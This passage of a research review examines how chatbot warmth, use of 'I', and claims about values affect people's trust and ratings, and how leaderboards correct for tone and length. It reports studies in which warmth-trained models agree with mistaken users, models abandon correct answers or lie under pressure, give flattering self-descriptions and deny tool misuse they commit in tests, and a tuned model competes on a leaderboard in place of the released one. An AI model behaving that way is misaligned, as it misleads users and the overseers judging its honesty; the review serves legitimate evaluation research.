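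The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer that ran only the standard tests could easily have missed the rise in errors.

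It's less clear which part of the warmth reduced accuracy. The warm replies contained validating language, which is close to agreement. A sentence such as "it makes sense that you feel that way" is harmless, but a model trained on thousands of them may learn to validate people's beliefs as well as their feelings. The cold replies lacked both validation and friendliness, so comparing them with the warm replies can't separate the effects of the two. A model might stay accurate if its training replies were friendly but didn't validate the user.

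Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. They also instructed three of the original models to be warmer. This had a weaker and less consistent effect than training, but it lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by up to 14 points when users were mistaken.

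### When appeal and accuracy move in opposite directions

Ibrahim and colleagues' training made each model warmer and less accurate, so a rater who gives even a small bonus for warmth gives it to the less accurate model. A developer that tried several amounts of this training and released the version users liked best could unintentionally choose a less truthful model.

Raters are also likely to notice the warmth before the errors. Warmth can appear in every reply, but the extra errors affect only about 7 answers in 100. A rater who asks five plain questions has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no extra errors, and many lay raters won't recognise one if it does appear.

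The problem could be worst in emotional conversations. Warmth training raised errors most when users were sad or mistaken, and a sad user may especially value a kind reply. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, people found the chatbot warmer and more human when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, though they didn't trust it more.

This danger is partly an inference. Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate how warm the models sounded, but reported no ratings of how honest the models seemed. Additional warmth may have little effect on trust, as Kadambi and colleagues' results suggest. Even then, the extra errors could mislead users, because they might believe a wrong answer whatever its tone.

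### Do people check a warm chatbot less?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot displayed an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could ask it more questions, search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

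Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm chatbot's first answers were rewritten from the neutral chatbot's with the same content, but they opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer of more help.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people consulted the chatbot further or turned to another AI tool or an ordinary website. The estimates were imprecise, so warmth could have moderately increased or decreased checking. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check elsewhere.

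When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often (p = 0.03). Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement, so someone who would accept half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of a warm one's.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this happened with wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If both estimates are right, warmth made people more willing to accept any answer the chatbot gave, which is more like leniency than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect may also be due to chance. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the estimate became smaller and was no longer significant (p = 0.077), although doubling the data should have made a real effect easier to detect. Warmth had no significant effect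 on how many questions people got right.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Three said it had helped, and four counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues take the others' silence as a sign that warmth works subconsciously, but it could equally mean that warmth didn't matter to most of them.

### An assistant that argues with experts

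*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a larger experiment by the same three researchers, tested whether people would follow an AI assistant over human experts. The 407 participants, all in Britain, were asked to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

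Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Warm versions added greetings, emojis and praise for the participant's questions. Tailored versions explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The table shows the results for each combination.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection | Competent trust (out of 7) |
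|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% | 5.1 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% | 4.8 |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% | 4.9 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% | 4.8 |

The assistant was most persuasive with neither warmth nor tailoring. Without tailoring, warmth reduced its persuasiveness by 7.7 points after adjustment for differences between participants. With tailoring, warmth had no significant effect, and averaged over both cases it made little difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise made people suspect it was trying to persuade them, but they didn't test either explanation.

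The warm tone had no detectable effect on decisions. Whatever the assistant's tone, more than half of the people who had approved the experts' budget changed their minds after talking to it. This shows that an assistant can have a large influence without sounding warm. The fictional dispute had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether these people were right to change their minds.

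The "competent trust" scale is the most relevant measure here, despite its name. It covers whether people see the assistant as honest, having integrity and providing unbiased information, which is closer to moral trust and perceived alignment than to a rating of ability. The estimated effect of warmth on this scale was −0.07 points, with a 95% margin of about a quarter of a point either way. Warmth is therefore unlikely to raise the score by more than 0.2 points, at least when it consists of greetings, praise and emojis. The earlier experiment that presented the same verdict in machine-like and friendly styles also found no significant overall effect of style on moral trust.

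These results conflict with those of Kadambi and colleagues less than they seem to. Participants rated Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared moderately warm assistants with warmer ones. Kadambi and colleagues found almost no gain in trust over that range either. Their participants also tried nine versions in turn, which would have made the differences in warmth more obvious than they are to someone who uses only one.

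### The discount for machine empathy

People's response to a kind message also depends on who they think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately varied whether a person or an AI system wrote a supportive message and which of the two the recipient was told had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones. But according to the University of Southern California, where the researchers worked, people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

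*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value empathy less when they believe it comes from AI. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described emotional situations and received empathic replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Ratings of these replies fell when participants suspected, without being prompted, that the human had used AI.

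The discount applied mainly to replies that stressed caring about the person or sharing their feelings. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that affective empathy did not raise trust in a chatbot that everyone knew was an AI. People may be fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but less willing to believe that it feels anything for them.

People also rate advice lower, not just expressions of feeling, when they believe it came from an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that an AI label made medical advice seem less empathic by 0.27 standard deviations and less reliable by 0.28. Advice attributed jointly to a human and an AI was rated no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. The labels didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so people didn't rate the AI-labeled advice lower on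 every question.

### Does the discount cancel the effect of warmth?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that participants in a study by Yin and colleagues felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labeled. The AI replies were better written, which roughly made up for people's reluctance to accept empathy from a machine.

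Closeness shows a similar pattern. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in online conversations designed to help strangers become friends. In emotional conversations, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. People's tendency to feel less close to a partner they believe is an AI therefore offers little protection when a company doesn't disclose that its friendly customer service agent is an AI and customers don't suspect it.

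People who judge alignment usually compare one model with another, and a penalty that applies equally to both doesn't change the gap between them. Suppose, for example, that raters deduct 0.6 points from any AI system and add 0.6 for a warm manner. A warm AI system would then score the same as a plain-spoken human, but 0.6 points higher than a plain-spoken AI system. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment all knew they were using AI, and they still trusted the warm versions more than the cold ones.

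The discount would narrow the gap between models if it were larger for the warmer one. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens when a model claims to share a user's feelings. The results give less reason to expect it when a model is only friendly or recognises what the user feels. Participants rated empathy and support, not honesty, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to judgments of alignment.

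Discounting a machine's kindness also doesn't help people tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one, because both carry the same AI label. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, an AI label lowered trust in a reply but had no significant effect on its influence. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* finds that people tend to choose a human when they can, even though they may rate AI empathy more highly. That preference affects where they go for comfort, but it may not make them more careful with a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

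## Saying "I": self-reference and claims about values or feelings

A man asks a chatbot whether his landlord can keep his deposit. The chatbot refers to itself in three sentences of its reply: "I found two rules that apply," "I'm glad you asked before moving out," and "I care about being honest, so I should add that the second rule has exceptions."

The "I" in "I found" is only a pronoun, and "two rules apply" would tell the man just as much. "I'm glad" claims a feeling, which wouldn't improve the legal advice even if the claim were true. "I care about being honest" claims a value. A model that has this value should mislead people less often than one that lacks it, so the claim amounts to a prediction about the model's behaviour. Only claims about values bear directly on alignment, and researchers can test them by comparing how a model describes itself with how it behaves.

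The claim doesn't depend on the pronoun. "This system values honesty" makes the same forecast without an "I".

### The pronoun on its own

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the pronoun "I" almost in isolation. They had 2,165 American adults ask what looked like a language model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. The prewritten answers were the same for everyone except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud.

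The pronoun "I" had no detectable effect on how human-like or trustworthy people found the system overall, but it did affect their ratings of individual answers on two of the five topics. With "I", people rated the medication answers as more accurate and less risky, and the career answers as less accurate and riskier. The abstract mentions only the medication result, which makes "I" look more consistently persuasive than it was. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the detailed medication answers sound expert and the career answers sound subjective.

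A false impression of accuracy would be most dangerous in answers about medication, so that result deserves a follow-up. The risk ratings are less informative than they seem, because the question was how risky it would be if the system got the information wrong. A low rating means an error would do little harm, not that an error is unlikely.

The voice had a broader effect, raising accuracy ratings across the topics as a whole and making the system seem slightly more human-like, by less than one point out of 25. Like the pronoun, it didn't change the overall trustworthiness rating. The voice may have mattered more partly because it lasted for the whole answer, while people could easily skip an opening phrase they had already seen several times. A chatbot that uses "I" throughout a long conversation might have a larger effect.

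*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same two manipulations to compare four generations among 1,530 American adults. Again, "I" had no overall effect, while speech made the system seem more human-like and more accurate. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate than older people did. But the generations didn't differ in how they responded to the pronoun or the voice. A panel of young raters might therefore rate every model lower without changing the models' ranking.

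The tutor in the original politeness experiment also didn't use "I"; it called itself "this computer". On current evidence, the word "I" is a weak social cue on its own.

### Seeing a mind and trusting it

Claims such as "I'm glad" might have a larger effect, because they suggest that a chatbot has feelings. If people trust a machine more when they think it has a mind, such claims would distort their judgments of its alignment. Participants in the 2024 pronoun experiment who found the system more human-like trusted it more, but the human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so some of that association was built into the measure.

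In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed people's beliefs about models directly. They showed 470 American adults without AI expertise either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much such models possess each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

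The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities from 4.5 in the other groups to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. It also raised ratings for emotional capacities from 1.6 to 2.2, still near the bottom of the scale. But it did not raise trust in models' outputs. People who saw it trusted them less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). The other two groups fell in between, so the gap may be due as much to the tool video raising trust as to the companion video lowering it.

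Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to another 604 people and asked them eight difficult factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Participants agreed with Theta about 77% of the time after the companion video and 74% after the tool video, a difference well within chance. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% of the consistent answers but only 57% of the contradictory ones, a larger drop than the one across all participants, from 85% to 62%. Thinking of the model as a machine seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, though this was one of several comparisons.

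The kind of mind people see in a machine also matters. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how conscious ChatGPT is and how capable it is of 20 mental states. Half of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half experience, such as fear and happiness. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about as often as the people receiving it.

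People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience followed it slightly less often. Ratings of its consciousness correlated at −0.10 with following its advice, and the data gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. But the same ratings correlated at +0.25 with how much people said they trusted its advice in general.

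A survey and a behavioural test would therefore lead to different conclusions about the same people. A user's safety depends on whether they follow bad advice, but a leaderboard built on ratings also depends on stated trust, the measure that rose with perceived consciousness. The study can't show that one causes the other, since people enthusiastic about AI may rate both highly. Feelings are also unlikely to matter much in a population quiz, and Colombatto and colleagues note that capacity for emotion may matter more in advice about relationships or mental health.

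Journalists and companies also describe AI in human terms, and critics worry that this misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Where one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

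When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the data favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The method could detect a change in opinion, because a separate set of articles about catastrophic risks made people more negative about AI and less confident in safety testing. The study, which had 815 participants in all, is good evidence that a single exposure to human-like description has little effect on opinions about AI. It didn't measure judgments of a particular model, so it is only indirect evidence about those, and repeated exposure might have more effect.

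People who see a mind in a model therefore don't reliably trust it more. They seem to rely on a model when they think it is intelligent, while attributing feelings to it makes no difference or slightly reduces their reliance. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot which claimed to share people's feelings seemed warmer but no more trustworthy. But none of these studies separated moral trust from performance trust, or had a model claim to be honest and then asked people how honest it seemed, which would be the most direct test for alignment.

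### What models claim to value and what they choose

Raters would have reason to give weight to a sentence like "I care about being honest" if such sentences were accurate. Researchers have tested their accuracy using the distinction in economics between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a language model's stated preferences as the principles it endorses in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios.

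In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the stated and revealed preferences of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care. They measured stated preferences by asking the models to choose between pairs of values, with questions such as "Which is more important to uphold". They measured revealed preferences by giving the models 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI is overstating the benefits of an experimental drug, but exposing this would deprive terminally ill children of treatment. If a model chooses to report the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues turned thousands of wins and losses into a ranking, much as chess federations rank players.

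The models' stated rankings of 16 values were not a useful guide to the rankings revealed by their choices. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and about 0 would mean they were unrelated. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about their values and first in their choices. With only 16 values, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.5 in either direction, so the negative signs don't show that the models do the opposite of what they claim.

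The low correlations may be due as much to the questions as to the models. It is hard to say whether privacy matters more than truthfulness without knowing the circumstances, so a model forced to pick one may pick almost arbitrarily. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions. With those answers left out, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, and it rose for other models too. When the models could also answer "depends" to the dilemmas, many did so in most cases, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

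The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow. The high figure is more relevant to claims a model volunteers, since it covers only preferences the model expressed when it had the option not to. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and did so consistently for the Claude models.

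It is also generous to call these choices "revealed". One of the dilemmas describes a deceptive AI and asks whether the model would obscure the truth in its report. The answer is another statement about what the model would do, although in a much more detailed situation. A stricter test would compare the model's statements with its measured behavior.

### Can a model predict its own conduct?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they actually do, using 12 model versions and nine behavioural tests. One test measures sycophancy by giving a model exam questions in many subjects, objecting to its correct answers, and recording how often it abandons them. The model also predicts how often it will do this in each subject. If it can predict its own behaviour, its predictions should be higher for the subjects in which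 it abandons correct answers more often.

Blandfort and Pawar's most important control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special information about itself, its predictions should be more accurate when the question is about itself. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour. The last column covers a test of lying under pressure, the closest match to a claim of honesty.

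| Basis of the prediction | All nine tests | Sycophancy | Lying under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Asked about itself, with the test items shown | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, with the test items shown | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

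Models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless when they had only a description of the situation. Seeing the exact test items helped, but even then models did no better when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI in general. The best predictor was the average behaviour of other models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, while the average for other models predicted fairly well in which subjects it would.

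Self-descriptions were also flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it behaved before training.

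These correlations measure how well a model identifies the *situations* in which it behaves badly, but a rater comparing two models needs to know whether the one that claims more of a virtue has more of it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing models' self-ratings with ratings of their answers. The two were largely unrelated. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the models described themselves quite well.

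Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to an encouraging result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that earlier studies asked about broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in humans. They instead asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, then gave them the task. For each model they varied the settings and instructions in 54 ways and checked whether the versions with stronger intentions acted accordingly.

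When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. When they came in separate conversations, it fell to −0.07 for sycophancy but only to 0.53 for honesty. The models' answers about sycophancy were similar in both cases, but their behaviour changed, apparently because the questionnaire worked like an instruction while it remained in the conversation. A chatbot that writes "I won't just agree with you" may therefore agree less for the rest of that chat without being any less sycophantic in the next one.

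The honesty result is encouraging but narrow, because the task measured how models handled their confidence in their own answers, not whether they lied. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled all the tasks, only two of the 11 models had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. On a test of implicit bias, versions that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped associations, including in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more stable but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

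### When a self-report deserves weight

Some self-reports predict behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for various tasks, then choose between two tasks in a separate session and carry out the one they chose. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to different recipients with a payment tool that always returned an error. They tried more times for recipients they had rated more favourably, with correlations of 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8.

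These reports may have worked better because they concern particular tasks and recipients, and a model has less to gain from a flattering answer about those than from one about its honesty. They might still reflect preferences that most models share, which the question about AI agents in general would help to detect. Specific questions also don't always get accurate answers. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick their typical behaviour from a list for 23 aspects of everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. Their answers only partly matched what they most often did.

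A model's self-report deserves weight if similar reports from the same model have matched its measured behaviour in separate conversations, and matched it better than a guess based on AI models in general. "I won't change a correct answer because you object" can meet this standard, since anyone can count how often the model changes its answer. "I care about being honest" must first be restated as a claim about similarly specific behaviour. Even a good record applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested, because further training can change the behaviour without changing the self-description.

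A model's admission of a fault probably deserves more weight than a denial, because models tend to describe themselves too favorably. Nearly all models deny that they would misuse a dangerous tool, including models that misuse one in tests, so a rater can't use the denial to identify the safe ones. A model that predicts it will sometimes give in to pressure is at least giving an unusual answer, and a developer should check whether the prediction is right.

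The man with the landlord has no such record to check, so he would do better to look up the second rule than to take comfort from the chatbot's account of its values.

### Whether chatbots should use "I"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interface design, has long argued that machines shouldn't refer to themselves as "I". He thinks this misleads people about what they are using and obscures its builders' responsibility. Some companies once took a similar position. Cohn and colleagues cite a guideline for the assistant Siri in which Apple told developers to avoid personal pronouns. They recommend that designers of language models also consider alternatives to these pronouns, mainly because of the medication result.

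Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, blames "I" for turning a search for information into a relationship, and links it to suicides among young people and to lonely users who fall in love with chatbots. The pronoun experiments don't support such a large effect, but they don't rule it out, because twenty prewritten answers about cooking and careers are very different from months of intimate conversation.

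The usual objection is that avoiding "I" makes conversation awkward. Cooperman quotes replies from ChatGPT that compare "I don't know" with the clumsier "This language model cannot answer that", and point out that nobody thinks a satnav is conscious because it announces "I have recalculated the route". She answers that a chatbot can leave itself out, with phrases such as "Try another approach" or "Not an answerable question here", which removes most of the awkwardness.

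Removing "I" can also make an answer less honest. "I don't know" describes a limit of the model, while "Not an answerable question here" can suggest that nobody could answer, which is misleading if the answer is in a textbook that the model failed to recall. Removing the pronoun could also make a chatbot sound more objective than it is. In the 2024 experiment, people rated career answers as more accurate when they came from "the system", and in Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy, agreement persuaded people more when they thought its source was objective.

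Dropping "I" would therefore probably do little to improve judgments of alignment, and in some contexts it might make them worse. It would be better to drop unsupported claims about values or feelings. A chatbot can keep "I found two rules" and "I don't know", which are short and clear, and leave out "I care about being honest" unless its developer can point to tests that support it. Evaluators can also remove such claims themselves before anyone rates the answers.

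## Social cues in preference votes, reward models and automated judges

An experiment can change a chatbot's tone without changing its claims, but the votes used to rank and train real models come from ordinary conversations, where tone, length and accuracy all vary at once. Researchers therefore have to look for statistical patterns in these votes to find out whether voters reward social cues. On one public leaderboard, voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but preferences for politeness and friendliness vary widely across datasets.

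### How a leaderboard turns votes into scores

A leaderboard can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the usual solution, which is to give each model a score and choose the scores that best predict the votes. The chance that one model beats another then depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the formula for reward models. In August 2024, the team added a second term, which they call style control:

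$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{score}_i - \text{score}_j + g(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. The variable *s* is a measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or number of emojis, and *g* is how much voters reward it. The computer estimates *g* and all the scores together. A model's score then describes how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own on that feature.

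In this invented example, models A and B meet in 2,000 votes. In half of them, B's answer is more cheerful, and B wins 55% of the time. In the other half, the two answers are equally cheerful, and B wins 47.5%. When the answers are equally cheerful, the second term is zero, so the difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 47.5/52.5, which puts B 0.10 below A. When B is more cheerful, the total is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or +0.20. Subtracting the score difference from this total gives *g* = 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30.

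B has won 51.25% of the votes and ranks above A without style control, but falls below A with it. Leaderboards usually rescale these scores to look like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, style control moves B from 9 points ahead to 17 points behind.

The calculation works only because B's tone varied. If B had been more cheerful every time, we couldn't tell from these votes whether people liked its cheerfulness or its advice. People running a real leaderboard can estimate *g* from votes on other models, but they then have to assume that voters reward cheerfulness equally in every model.

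The number *g* has the same role as *c* in the earlier formula for a rater's judgment, but nothing here measures conduct. The adjusted score still reflects everything else that voters like, and errors they didn't notice don't lower it. Style control can correct for voters' leniency towards cheerful models, but not for a loss of sensitivity.

### Length, formatting and waiting time

Li and colleagues first controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, which have little to do with social behaviour. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens (pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell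 below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

A second leaderboard shows similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's next answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

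Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. That would be a social response, since a person who pauses before answering can seem thoughtful. But slower models may also write better answers in ways the controls don't capture.

Neither analysis controls for tone directly. Controlling for length may remove part of tone's effect, because a sympathetic or encouraging answer is often longer than a curt one with the same advice.

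### Arena's analysis of tone

In April 2025, Arena added tone and emojis to its controls. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to classify the chatbot's tone in each chat into one of five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive", and instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

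The analysts also fitted the formula using only emojis and tone, without formatting. Positive tone still had a strong positive effect, while neutral and negative tones had negative effects. They reported how often answers in one tone beat answers in another.

| Tone of the first answer | Tone of the second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
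| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. When Scale AI's leaderboard opened, 120 points separated the first and last of its 13 models. If tone alone produced a 100-point lead, a very cheerful model could rank above many better ones.

Some of the advantage probably has causes other than tone. These are raw win rates, and an answer can sound flat because it is a refusal or because the model had little to contribute. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also be better answers. Tone is hard to separate from conduct in very negative answers too. Arena attributes their success to users who ask the chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases, an insulting answer does what the user intended, unlike a refusal or a softened joke.

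Llama 4 Maverick is an extreme case, because the version that competed on Arena was not the version that Meta released. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI model compare the two sets of answers. The Arena version's answers were more enthusiastic in at least 95% of the comparisons, used more personal pronouns in at least 94%, and were longer in nearly all of them. Because the two versions differed so much in manner, votes for the Arena version are poor evidence of how people would have judged the public one.

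These rankings are out of date, since newer models have replaced all the ones named here. In a 2025 post, Arena announced plans to add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard. Neither that post nor the 2024 one covers the current ranking, so readers would need to check which controls apply to it before treating a high rank as a sign of substance.

### Do people choose the more polite answer?

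Arena's five categories mix politeness, warmth and excitement. Findeis and colleagues separated them by testing 40 traits one at a time. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, or to mark the trait as not applicable. They then checked how often people had chosen the answer showing more of the trait.

The results come from three datasets: Arena data from the summer of 2024; MultiPref, which contains judgments by experts and non-experts; and PRISM, which consists of conversations about controversial subjects and values. The table converts the results into the share of choices that went to the answer with more of each trait, so 50% means no preference.

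| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| Friendlier | 70% | 53% | 61% |
| More empathetic | 72% | 54% | 64% |
| More use of "I", "we" and "you" | 63% | 49% | 51% |
| Longer | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| More factually correct | 75% | 68% | 75% |

Arena voters were almost indifferent to politeness and friendliness, but raters in the other two datasets clearly favoured them. The result for pronouns is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the word "I" had little effect by itself.

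The figures don't show that politeness caused anyone's choice. Each figure measures one trait separately, and MultiPref's raters also liked long answers, so they may have chosen some friendly answers for their length. The last row is less reassuring than it looks because "factually correct" there is Gemini's judgment. In a check against human annotators, Gemini agreed with them only 64% of the time about which of two answers was more correct.

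Politeness is also hard to measure. Findeis and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons between models with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator instead of Gemini. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means more polite than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.47 with the Gemini annotator and −0.22 with Claude. The two annotators' scores for length hardly differed.

Arena's own analysis found a much stronger preference for a positive tone, but it compared answers that differed more in tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in that analysis, while the table counts every pair in which one answer seemed at all friendlier. Enthusiasm is closer to what Arena measured, and the more enthusiastic answer won about 58% of the time in Findeis and colleagues' Arena data. The two analyses also used different votes.

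### Polite but not human-like

*HumT DumT* seems to show the opposite, because it found that people slightly preferred less human-like answers. It measures human-likeness by using GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". For example, "Hello!" is more probable after "He said" or "She said", while a line of code is more probable after "It said".

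The preferred answers scored lower on this measure in all five datasets, with the largest difference, about 4%, in PRISM. The exception was greetings, where people slightly favoured the more human-like answer, though that difference could be due to chance. On Arena, the pattern held within every topic, so it did not arise only because people ask about code more often than about their lives.

PRISM's raters preferred polite answers and less human-like ones. These preferences are compatible because an answer can be both polite and impersonal. The raters chose the more casual answer only about 35% of the time.

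The two studies' results do conflict on warmth. In PRISM, people mostly chose the answer that Gemini rated friendlier, but *HumT DumT* reports that preferred answers were less warm. It measures warmth by whether the text is more likely to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said", and it scores only the first 300 characters. That gives a lot of weight to openings such as "Happy to help!", while Gemini compared whole answers. People may like a considerate answer but dislike a chatty introduction.

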